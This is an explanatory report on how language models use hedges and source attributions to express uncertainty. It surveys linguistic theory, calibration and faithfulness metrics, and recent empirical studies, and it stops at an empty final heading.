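# How language models express uncertainty through hedging and source attribution

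## Hedging words, source phrases and what a speaker commits to

Hedging and source attribution are two ways of qualifying a claim. Hedging weakens the claim with a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think". Source attribution presents the claim as coming from somewhere else, as in "according to the report". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same phrases, and readers have to decide how much weight to give their answers. Linguists and philosophers worked out most of the relevant distinctions for human speakers before chatbots existed.

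### One question, four answers

Someone asks when a bridge opened and gets one of these replies:

- "The bridge opened in 1932."
- "The bridge probably opened in 1932."
- "I think the bridge opened in 1932."
- "According to the city's website, the bridge opened in 1932."

Suppose the date is wrong and the bridge opened in 1934. All four speakers mentioned the same year, but the listener has a different complaint against each.

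The first speaker's error is the hardest to excuse. In *Hedged testimony*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues that a plain declarative sentence signals that the speaker knows what it states. That is why listeners may fairly ask "How do you know that?" and may blame a speaker who turns out not to have known. Nobody can know something false, so giving a false date is enough to put this speaker in the wrong, though circumstances such as a misprinted plaque may excuse the error.

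A speaker who says that something "probably" happened in 1932 signals only that the date is probable on their evidence, which is compatible with a true date of 1934. They are at fault if their evidence never favoured 1932. A listener can challenge them by asking "Why is that probable?", but "How do you know?" fits only the unhedged claim. A speaker who says "I think" has to think it and be able to explain why. Van Elswyk derives all three cases from a single rule, which he calls the positional norm. Under this rule, a speaker should use a sentence only if they are in the epistemic position it signals, whether that is knowing, thinking, guessing or having evidence that makes the thing likely.

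The fourth speaker is responsible first for reporting the website accurately. If the site gives 1934 and the speaker misread it, the speaker is at fault. If the site does give 1932, the speaker can refer any complaint about the date to the city. Van Elswyk treats this right to defer as an ordinary feature of repeating what one has been told, but limits it to claims no stronger than the source's. If the website reads "probably opened in 1932" and the speaker drops the "probably", the speaker alone has to defend the added certainty.

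The fourth speaker doesn't have to believe the date either. Van Elswyk points out that people can say "I heard" about something they don't believe. "The bridge opened in 1932, I heard, but I don't believe that" makes sense, whereas "I conclude that it opened in 1932, but I don't believe that" does not. Even so, a speaker who knows the right date and replies with the website's wrong one has reported the website correctly but still misled the person who asked.

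The four replies differ in commitment, the degree to which a speaker vouches for the truth of a claim and can be blamed if it is false. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens this commitment. An attribution phrase presents a claim as coming from a source. Epistemic markers are a wider class that covers any expression of how certain the speaker is, including phrases that strengthen commitment, such as "definitely". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give "I am sure that" as another example, and note that it makes a claim more persuasive but brings closer scrutiny if the claim turns out to be false.

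An evidential is a word or grammatical ending that shows how the speaker got the information. English mostly uses optional words such as "reportedly" for this, while Turkish builds it into the past tense of the verb. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, give the textbook example. The verb in "Ahmet saw Ali" takes the ending *-DI* if the speaker witnessed the event and *-mIş* if the speaker inferred it or heard about it from someone. Evidentials can overlap with source attributions and hedges. "Reportedly" is an evidential that attributes the claim to an unnamed source, and Benton and van Elswyk, in *Hedged Assertion*, also count it as a hedge.

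Philosophers disagree about what commitment consists in. Some hold that to assert something is to represent oneself as knowing it. Benton and van Elswyk think the way hedges behave favours this view. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, but it sounds absurd without "I believe", as one would expect if speakers hedge to avoid representing themselves as knowing. Others hold that to assert something is to take on an obligation, such as defending the claim with evidence when asked, and that asserting need not involve representing the speaker's state of mind. Neither account applies easily to a language model, because it is disputed whether a model knows anything in the relevant sense and unclear what holding it to an obligation would involve.

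The listener's side applies better to language models. On van Elswyk's account, a listener who has only the speaker's word to go on is entitled to a position as strong as the one the speaker signalled, and no stronger. "It's possible that the bridge opened in 1932" doesn't entitle anyone to believe that it did. Hedges are useful because without them a speaker who isn't sure would have to stay silent or bluff. But they can also be overused. A speaker who knows the date and says "I think" breaks no rule, because anyone who knows something also thinks it, but the listener gets less than the speaker could have given. A chatbot that attached "I think" to everything would likewise give its users less than it could.

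### Blurring the claim and backing away from it

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the word "hedge" into linguistics in the early 1970s for expressions that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy, such as "sort of" in "a penguin is sort of a bird". "Probably" instead expresses a speaker's uncertainty about a claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) distinguished the two kinds of hedge in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of physicians talking to one another in a pediatric intensive-care unit. By van Elswyk's account, the physicians used a hedge about every fifteen seconds.

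Their first class, approximators, makes the content of a claim less precise. Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, describes two kinds: adaptors such as "sort of", which extend a term to an untypical case, and rounders such as "about", which mark a figure as inexact. The second class, shields, changes the speaker's commitment to a claim but not its content. In a physician's report, for example, "His feet were sort of blue" describes a different colour from "His feet were blue", while "I think his feet were blue" describes the same colour with less commitment.

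Shields come in two kinds. Plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "probably", express the speaker's own doubt. Attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates", attribute the degree of certainty to someone else. This report treats hedging and attribution together because both are shields. The second, third and fourth replies about the bridge give the same date as the first, but their speakers commit to it less. The three differ in whether the listener should judge the date by the speaker's evidence or the city's.

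Later linguists have criticized this scheme. In the most cited criticism, Skelton (1988) argues that approximators and shields are distinct only when sentences are considered in the abstract, and that in real talk an approximator can function as a shield. Varttala agrees, and Markkanen and Schröder, in the European University Viadrina's *Hedging*, ask what anyone gains from the division beyond a convenient way to limit their data. The criticism is fair as far as speakers' motives go. A guide who says "around 1932" may be protecting herself in the same way as one who says "I think 1932".

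But the division is useful for checking answers. If the bridge opened in 1934, "The bridge opened around 1932" is true, and that claim can be checked on its own. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" gets the year wrong, but the speaker may still have been right to say "probably". To find out whether a speaker uses "probably" well, one has to gather many claims the speaker marked with it and see how many were true. "Hedge" is therefore best kept for expressions that weaken commitment, excluding approximators such as "around", which is also how van Elswyk and Benton use it.

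Not everyone keeps to that usage, so counts of hedges vary. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, annotated spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon and found at least one hedge in 1,424 of the 5,508 lines. They counted "kind of" and many uses of "like" and "just" as hedges, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the speakers doubted what they were saying.

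Searching for a fixed list of words doesn't work either, because the same words hedge in one conversation and not in another. "I think it opened in 1932" is a hedged answer about the bridge if the question is "When did the bridge open?", but an unhedged answer about the speaker's opinion if the question is "When do *you* think it opened?" Benton and van Elswyk make the same point about "probably", which is part of the claim and doesn't hedge it in a reply to "Who probably left the party?"

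### What naming a source does

"Shield" is too narrow a term for "according to her" because it suggests that the phrase always serves to protect the speaker. Koev, in *Parentheticality, Assertion Strength, and Polarity*, observes that speakers sometimes name a source to make a claim more believable and sometimes to reduce or remove their responsibility for it. Speakers also sometimes just want to tell the listener what the source says.

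The role of a source phrase depends on the question being answered. If a colleague proofreading the city's website asks what date it gives for the bridge's opening, "According to the website, it opened in 1932" answers her completely, even if the date is wrong. If she asks when the bridge opened, the date is the main point and the source phrase is secondary. Simons (2007), in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, describes this pattern for verbs such as "hear" and "think", where the embedded clause carries the main point and the verb often indicates where the claim came from and how reliable it is.

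In that supporting role, the source phrase can make the claim more or less credible. "According to the engineer who built it, the bridge opened in 1932" gives the listener a reason to accept the date. "According to a man in the pub, the bridge opened in 1932" suggests that the speaker is reluctant to vouch for it. The grammar is identical, so the difference seems to come from what the speaker and listener think of the source.

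Karakaş and Şimşek's experiment offers some evidence that speakers do adjust their commitment in this way. They gave 75 native speakers of Turkish sentences with the final word missing. Some began with a trustworthy source ("According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...") and some with a doubtful one ("According to the lady next door, the water ..."). After the trustworthy sources, people chose *-DI*, the ending that goes with stronger commitment, in 48.5% of completions and *-mIş* in 23.1%. After the doubtful sources, the figures were 36.5% and 33.9%. (The remaining completions used neither.) Both kinds of opening name an outside source, so *-mIş* should have been equally common after each if it marked only hearsay. The shift is moderate, *-DI* was still the more common ending after doubtful sources, and scholars of Turkish dispute whether *-DI* marks direct evidence or is just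 a past tense. Still, the result is hard to explain if "according to" always reduces the speaker's commitment by the same amount.

A citation offered as evidence differs from an attribution phrase. Suppose a guidebook writer states "The bridge opened in 1932" and adds a footnote to the city's archive. The writer has asserted the date outright and is wrong if it is false. The footnote gives readers a way to check the claim and perhaps a reason to trust it, but the writer is still the one making the claim. If the writer had instead put "According to the city's archive, the bridge opened in 1932", the report of the source could be accurate even if the date were wrong.

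This matters for chatbots because many of them now search for documents and attach links to their answers. Engineers who evaluate such systems often use "attribution" to mean the connection between a claim and the document that supports it. An answer can score well on attribution in this sense without using phrases like "according to", and can use many such phrases without linking to any document.

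### How a language model comes to write these words

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, called the token probability. A program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can record these, look in them for information that the finished text doesn't show, or alter them and see how the text changes.

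Token probability is sometimes a rough guide to a model's confidence in a claim, but it also depends on how else the sentence could be worded. After "The bridge opened in", a low probability for "1932" might mean that the model gives other years a higher probability, or only that the sentence could equally well continue with "May" or "the spring of".

Developers set a language model's adjustable numbers in stages. The first stage, usually the largest, trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training procedure repeatedly changes the numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This stage does not reward truth as such. The text includes encyclopedias, court reports and forum arguments, and to predict it well, a model has to learn where writers put "probably" and what kind of statement tends to follow "according to".

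At this point, a model continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. To change that, developers use instruction tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a smaller collection of requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model learns both the content of those answers and their style, including how often they hedge.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences, in which case people compare answers and developers typically train a second model to predict which one they would choose. Or they may come from graded tasks, where a program checks the result of a calculation or runs the model's code against tests. Both kinds of scores can affect hedging even if nobody intends them to. For example, if raters prefer answers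 that sound confident, the model will use "probably" less often.

When people hedge, their wording usually reflects how unsure they feel. Paige and colleagues recount a 1993 experiment in which people who struggled to recall the answers to trivia questions voiced more doubt when they felt less sure that they knew. A later multiple-choice test showed that the feeling was accurate, and follow-up work found that listeners read the signals correctly. We can't assume the same of a language model, which learned where to put "probably" from other people's sentences and from raters' preferences. Its hedges might track how often its claims are true (the subject of calibration), the probabilities it gives to its own answers, some state in its activations, or nothing at all.

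The other question is what process an attribution phrase triggers in a model. "According to the city's website" might switch the model into a separate way of producing text that training has tied to such cues. Or the model might interpret the phrase much as a human reader would, using its meaning and the context to work out what it conveys, including what the speaker implies without stating (an implicature). Philosophers have tests for ambiguity that distinguish a word with two meanings, such as "bank", from a word with one meaning and many uses. One could try applying these tests to a neural network to find out which process it uses.

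## What makes a hedge calibrated

A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast. Applying the same test to "probably" requires knowing what probability the word conveys. Some fields, such as intelligence analysis, have standard meanings for such words, but ordinary conversation doesn't, so researchers ask readers what they take the words to mean.

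### The probability readers hear

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They tested 14 expressions, including "almost certain", "possible" and "highly unlikely". They used everyday statements that readers couldn't check, such as that someone's boss has two pets, to minimize the influence of readers' own opinions.

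As a group, the participants ranked the expressions in the expected order, but individuals differed a good deal. Two people's answers for the same expression fell on the same five-point step only about 18% of the time. On average, the most common answer for an expression accounted for only about 28% of responses. This test is strict because it counts 70 and 75 as a disagreement, but other studies have found differences too large for rounding to explain. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

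Some of this variation is systematic. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is more common or its consequences are worse. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. The probability a hedge conveys therefore depends on context, and a single figure for "possible" is an average over many contexts and readers.

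Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings of whole sentences because chatbots hedge in more ways than a short list of words can cover. They used four language models to write answers at five levels of confidence. Five crowdworkers then rated each of 10,000 sentences from these answers from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings between 45 and 65, while an answer beginning "I'm positive that" got between 85 and 95. A plain statement that a meeting took place in South Carolina got between 70 and 85, so an unhedged sentence didn't sound completely certain to these raters.

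Those ranges are much narrower than the one for "possible", but Tao and colleagues had filtered out most of the disagreement. For each level of confidence, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average rating from workers who had reliably followed the instructions. That left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the final set. The filter removed careless answers, but it must also have removed honest but unusual ones. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

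The two studies also differ in that Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, while Tao and colleagues asked how confident the answer sounded. A reader deciding whether to use an answer has to judge how likely it is to be true, which also depends on how much they trust the source. If a chatbot has a poor record, its answer can sound 90% sure even though the reader should be much less confident in it.

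### How models interpret the same words

Belem and colleagues asked ten language models in use in 2024 their questions. Seven gave answers closer to the typical human reading than individual people did. The researchers couldn't explain where this ability came from, since they knew of no similar task in public instruction-tuning data.

They then repeated the test with general-knowledge statements, some true and some false, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mars". The task was still to judge how certain the speaker was, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have affected the answer. It made little difference to people's answers. The six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. The models seem to have confused the speaker's certainty with their own estimate of whether the statement was true.

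Many studies of hedging use one language model to judge how certain another model's answer sounds. This could distort their results. If the judging model gives "possibly" a lower probability when the claim is false, the hedges will seem better calibrated than they are for a human reader.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models, mostly small ones but also GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about topics such as floods, cancer and gambling. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities.

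At first, the models had to estimate the probability from a hundred samples. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave it to them directly, and the problem remained, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing the right phrase, not just doing the statistics. However, the scores also fell when a model left some of the seven phrases unused, so a cautious model that avoided "virtually certain" could lose points without putting any two probabilities in the wrong order.

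### Whether hedges change what readers do

A hedge protects readers only if they act on it. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that people in the United States relied heavily on a model's answers when it expressed confidence, and about as heavily when it simply stated the answer without a hedge.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared English with French, German and Japanese in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing and showed them difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Participants saw only the opening of the model's response, for example "I think it's...", without the answer itself, so they had to decide from the question and the wording whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

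English-speaking readers tend to rely less on a model when it hedges, but the effect of a hedge depends on the language. Japanese speakers relied on answers with certainty markers of every strength, including hedges, more often in Japanese than in English. For weak and moderate markers, reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English. One plausible explanation is that Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that listeners learn less from a hedge about how certain the speaker is. Translating each English hedge into its closest Japanese equivalent might therefore make an answer sound more certain than the original.

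Rathi and colleagues combined reliance with error rates in a measure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of confidently worded answers that are wrong × share of confidently worded answers that people rely on

For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate gives 7.5% in English (11.3% × 66.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%). These estimates are rough because the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Multiplying them also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, but someone who can see the whole answer may notice that it is implausible.

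Showing people that an answer is uncertain doesn't always make them more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on displays of uncertainty rather than hedging words. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the uncertainty of the relations stated in an answer made them click on fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Hedging words may or may not reduce checking in the same way, but even when readers rely less on a hedged answer, they don't necessarily check it.

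### Three standards

Three quantities matter when judging a hedge *w*. R(*w*) is the probability readers infer from it. T(*w*) is the share of claims marked with it that are true. C(*w*) is the model's average internal confidence in those claims, estimated from its token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers.

Linguistic calibration compares what readers hear with the facts:

T(*w*) = R(*w*)

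If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, the hedge is calibrated when about 70% of the claims the model marks as "likely" are true. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for stated probabilities as E[*Y* | *S*] = *S*. Here *S* is the stated probability, *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and E[*Y* | *S*] is how often the event happens when the speaker states *S*. If a radiologist gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of pneumonia, 30% of them should have it.

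Other researchers use "calibration" differently. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues require only that stronger phrases go with higher probabilities. By their account, Band and colleagues (2024) call a long text linguistically calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions of their own. This definition is closer to what readers need, since they respond to the whole answer, not just one word.

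Faithfulness compares what readers hear with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score it separately for each answer. For an answer that makes *n* claims, with the sum taken over those claims:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

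Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging only from the answer, so it plays the role of R for a single sentence. To estimate confidence, Yona and colleagues put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the claim:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / 20)

Suppose a model answers "I think the bridge opened in 1932", and 8 of 20 further answers give a different year. The model's confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If readers would give the sentence an 80% chance of being true, the sentence's faithfulness is 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8. Hedging too much lowers the score just as hedging too little does. Yona and colleagues used a language model to score the wording and spot contradictions. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

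Averaging these faithfulness scores over many answers can overrate a model that never hedges. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, and a model that is usually confident scores high without adapting its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten levels of confidence and weight each level equally, which gives a model that never hedges a score of about 0.5.

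Model-internal consistency leaves readers out. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that a model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it in a regular way, for example only when its confidence is high. They take all the sentences in a dataset *D* that contain the hedge and average the model's internal confidence in them:

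C(*w*, *D*) = (1/*N*) × Σ confidence in each sentence containing *w*

*N* is the number of such sentences. The standard requires this average to stay about the same from one dataset to another:

C(*w*, *D*₁) ≈ C(*w*, *D*₂)

A model can pass a test of stability even if its hedges carry no information, for example if its confidence averages 0.8 behind every expression from "doubtful" to "definitely". Liu and Cohan therefore also measure how much average confidence differs between hedges within a dataset, and whether the hedges rank in the same order across datasets.

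### An invented example

In this made-up example, 200 of a model's answers to history questions contain the word "probably", and 120 of them (60%) are right. Readers take the word to mean a 75% chance of being right, and the model's internal confidence in the 200 answers averages 90%.

Readers take "probably" to mean a likelihood 15 points higher than the model's accuracy, so linguistic calibration fails. The word also understates the model's internal confidence by 15 points, so faithfulness fails as well.

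Changing the word can't solve both problems because the model is overconfident, with an average internal confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60%. If developers trained it to use a weaker phrase that conveyed 60%, its answers would be linguistically calibrated, but the gap between wording and confidence would grow to 30 points. A phrase that conveyed 90% would match the model's average confidence but lead readers to expect 30 points more accuracy than they got.

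Suppose the same model also says "probably" in 200 answers about geography, where its internal confidence averages 60%. Model-internal consistency then fails too, because the word goes with 90% confidence in history and 60% in geography. A reader would have to know the subject to infer the model's confidence from "probably".

Pooling the subjects would hide the problem, because internal confidence averages 75% over all 400 answers, the same as the confidence conveyed to readers. Yona and colleagues avoid this by measuring the gap for each answer before averaging. By this measure, the average faithfulness of these 400 answers could be at most 0.85.

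### Why one error score suits numbers better than words

Researchers often sum up calibration in a single figure called expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 100 answers at 60% and gets 60 right. Its ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

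A figure like 65% can be compared directly with a frequency, although numbers can be vague too, since speakers round and listeners expect them to. Someone has to convert a verbal hedge into a number first, so the score depends on the conversion as well as on the model. In the history example, "probably" has an error of 0.15 if it stands for 75%, but no error if it stands for 60%, although the model's answers are identical.

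Using one number per word also hides disagreement among readers. Suppose half of them take a word to mean 40%, the other half take it to mean 80%, and 60% of the claims marked with it are true. The average reading is 60%, so the ECE is zero, even though every reader is off by 20 points.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by representing each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. Their curve for "maybe", for example, could peak at 50% and fall on either side. They fitted these curves to a survey of how radiologists interpret such phrases. Each claim is then split across bins according to how much of its phrase's curve falls in each. For the word that some readers take to mean 40% and others 80%, this method gives an ECE of 0.20, which equals each reader's error.

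A phrase that readers interpret in widely varying ways therefore can't score zero on its own, however carefully a model uses it. That seems fair if the aim is to inform readers. Correcting a phrase also works differently from correcting a number. An engineer can lower a stated 70% to 65% but can't make "likely" slightly weaker, so the method of Wang and colleagues swaps phrases. For instance, it might replace 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

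An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero doesn't guarantee useful hedges. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a 60% hedge to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its hedges don't help readers tell which answers are correct. Tao and colleagues therefore also measure how well a model's wording separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### Where the standards disagree

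A faithful model can still mislead people when its confidence is misplaced. Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1932", gives the same year all 20 times it is asked again, and is wrong. The answer is almost perfectly faithful, since the model is confident and its wording is too. It may also pass a test of model-internal consistency, because Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a hedge as a marker in its own right. Linguistic calibration can't be judged from a single answer, but if many of the model's plain statements are false, measuring it will show that readers are getting too strong an impression.

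Politeness causes a different problem. As Ulmer and colleagues note, people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status. Suppose a chatbot is certain that a user has misread a date and writes "I think you may have misread the date". If readers take this to mean 60%, the answer is unfaithful, and many such answers together would also fail linguistic calibration because nearly all of them would be true. If readers recognize the hedge as politeness and take it to mean near certainty, both problems mostly disappear. A fixed table of what hedges mean would wrongly penalize the chatbot in that case, so R has to be measured in context. Model-internal consistency could still fail, because the chatbot would use "I think" when it is certain in polite corrections and when it is in real doubt elsewhere.

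"It is uncertain" and "I am uncertain" can describe different things. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be mainly about the speaker's knowledge, and "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance in the world. A model can be quite sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Likewise, a model can state with full confidence that "It is uncertain when the bridge opened, because the records burned," which is a claim about the evidence and may be true or false.

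Repeated sampling can fail to distinguish a model's ignorance of a fact from uncertainty about a random outcome. If a researcher asks a model 20 times how a fair coin will land and gets ten heads and ten tails, the split looks the same as if the model didn't know a fact. Yona and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by using only unambiguous questions with a single correct answer. In other settings, an evaluator has to identify what a sentence claims before scoring its hedge. For example, "It is uncertain when the bridge opened" should count as a claim about the records, not as a weak assertion of a particular year.

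Linguistic calibration is the most useful standard for a reader deciding whether to act on an answer, because it concerns how often the claims are true. Testing it requires an answer key and many claims. Checking faithfulness can show whether a model's wording leaves out doubt that appears when the same question is asked again. Researchers can do this even when nobody knows the right answer. Model-internal consistency is mainly useful to developers. If a model's "probably" always went with 90% internal confidence, they could write a program to replace it with a word that readers would understand as 90%, though the claims might still be true only 60% of the time.

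## How well models' hedges match their accuracy and confidence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues asked five language models plain factual questions, and none of the models hedged a single answer. They tested Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from PopQA, a dataset that covers many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. Yet on PopQA, even the most confident model had an average internal confidence of only about 80%, judging by how often it contradicted itself when asked again.

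Yona and colleagues tested faithfulness, the match between how certain an answer sounds and the model's internal confidence. All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 that a model gets if it never hedges. Telling them to hedge when unsure helped some of them. Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study, but its score on Natural Questions reached only 0.59. When the researchers added worked examples to the instruction, its PopQA score fell back to 0.53. The models' hedges had little to do with their confidence, since they often hedged when they were confident and answered without hedging when they weren't.

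Later studies cover newer models and the other two standards. Linguistic calibration compares hedges with accuracy, while model-internal consistency requires a model to use each hedge at a consistent level of internal confidence.

### Prompting models to hedge

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten datasets, including mathematics and science exams as well as trivia. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four short instructions for each model and dataset, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. No single instruction worked best for every model.

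Liu and colleagues' own method, also called MetaFaith, uses longer instructions. A capable model such as GPT-4o writes them from a template, and the developer puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The most successful version describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges. On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 under a basic instruction to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to 0.74. The largest reported improvement is 61%, and accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred MetaFaith answers to those written under the basic instruction 83% of the time.

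A control experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, contributes less to the gains than they claim. When they removed the descriptions of self-awareness from the prompt but kept the advice on hedging, GPT-4o mini still scored 0.69, which preserved about two-thirds of its full gain. The three other models kept roughly half of their gains or more.

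A model can score 0.75 without matching its wording to its confidence, because the scoring method gives every level of confidence equal weight. If a model phrased every answer so that readers gave it a 50% chance of being true, the gap between 0.5 and the model's confidence would average 0.25 across all levels from 0 to 1, and the model would score 0.75. Some of the gain from prompting could therefore come from hedging everything more.

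Liu and Cohan gave four models an instruction that described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty. In all four, the average confidence behind different hedges became more alike, so the choice of hedge indicated less about the model's confidence.

Techniques for matching confidence to accuracy don't reliably improve faithfulness either. Liu and colleagues tested three of them with four models on four datasets. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's token probabilities using one learned number, raised faithfulness in half of the 16 tests. The other two techniques lowered it from above 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.29. One has the model list facts and reflect before giving its confidence, and the other gives more weight to the relevant words when estimating uncertainty. The size of the drop is hard to interpret. A model whose answers covered every level of confidence would score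 at least about 0.25, so the lowest scores must come from tests in which some levels had no answers.

### Hedges compared with stated percentages

An answer can faithfully express a model's confidence and still be false. Tao and colleagues tested linguistic calibration by comparing how confident models' answers sounded with how often they were right. To score the wording, they trained a small model on human ratings of hedged sentences. On new sentences, its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the prompt from Yona and colleagues. The small model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on ratings from the same pool of raters used in the test.

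Tao and colleagues asked the models each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to hedge if unsure. They compared the hedges with other signs of confidence, including the percentage a model gives when asked for one and the agreement in meaning among its repeated answers. Besides expected calibration error (ECE), they measured AUROC, the probability that a sign indicates more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the sign separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

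The instruction to hedge affected models very differently. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its separation rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's error stayed at 0.47, and its separation rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

The order reversed when the models stated percentages instead. GPT-5's percentages separated right from wrong answers fairly well, at 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's did no better than chance, at 0.49. A developer's figure for numerical confidence therefore can't replace a test of hedging words.

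Refusals also need to be distinguished from hedges. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when measuring separation, but left it out of the calibration error. A model could therefore separate right from wrong very well without hedging, if it declined the questions it would have got wrong and answered the rest flatly. Refusals may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4's separation score of 0.82. Hedging every answer equally can't explain the score by itself, because it would produce a separation of 0.5.

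Averaged over models, hedges produced on instruction did almost as well as agreement among repeated answers, which takes much more computation. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, these hedges gave the lowest calibration error on all three datasets in the study, at about 0.2. GPT-5's hedges improved when it reasoned longer before answering. Tao and colleagues are more optimistic about prompting than Yona and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues compared hedges with accuracy rather than with internal confidence.

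### The accuracy behind a hedge

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked whether answers with a particular hedge that are right, say, 70% of the time on one set of questions are right equally often on another. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets, including yes-or-no questions, mathematics, medicine and law. For each hedge, they calculated how often answers containing it were right.

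These figures predicted accuracy fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On questions from a different dataset, the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for percentages that the models stated themselves. The order of the hedges also changed between datasets. The average correlation between their rankings on two datasets was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

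The accuracy of answers with a given hedge tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset. A speaker who hedged well would say "probably" less often and "possibly" more often on a harder exam, so the answers given with each word would stay roughly as accurate as usual. On harder datasets, the models instead used the same words for less reliable answers.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask readers what the hedges conveyed, so their study covers only part of linguistic calibration. But if readers take "likely" to mean about the same probability in law as in arithmetic, it can't be calibrated in both when answers hedged with it are correct more often in one than in the other. The more accurate models had steadier hedges, though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

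### A private dialect of hedging

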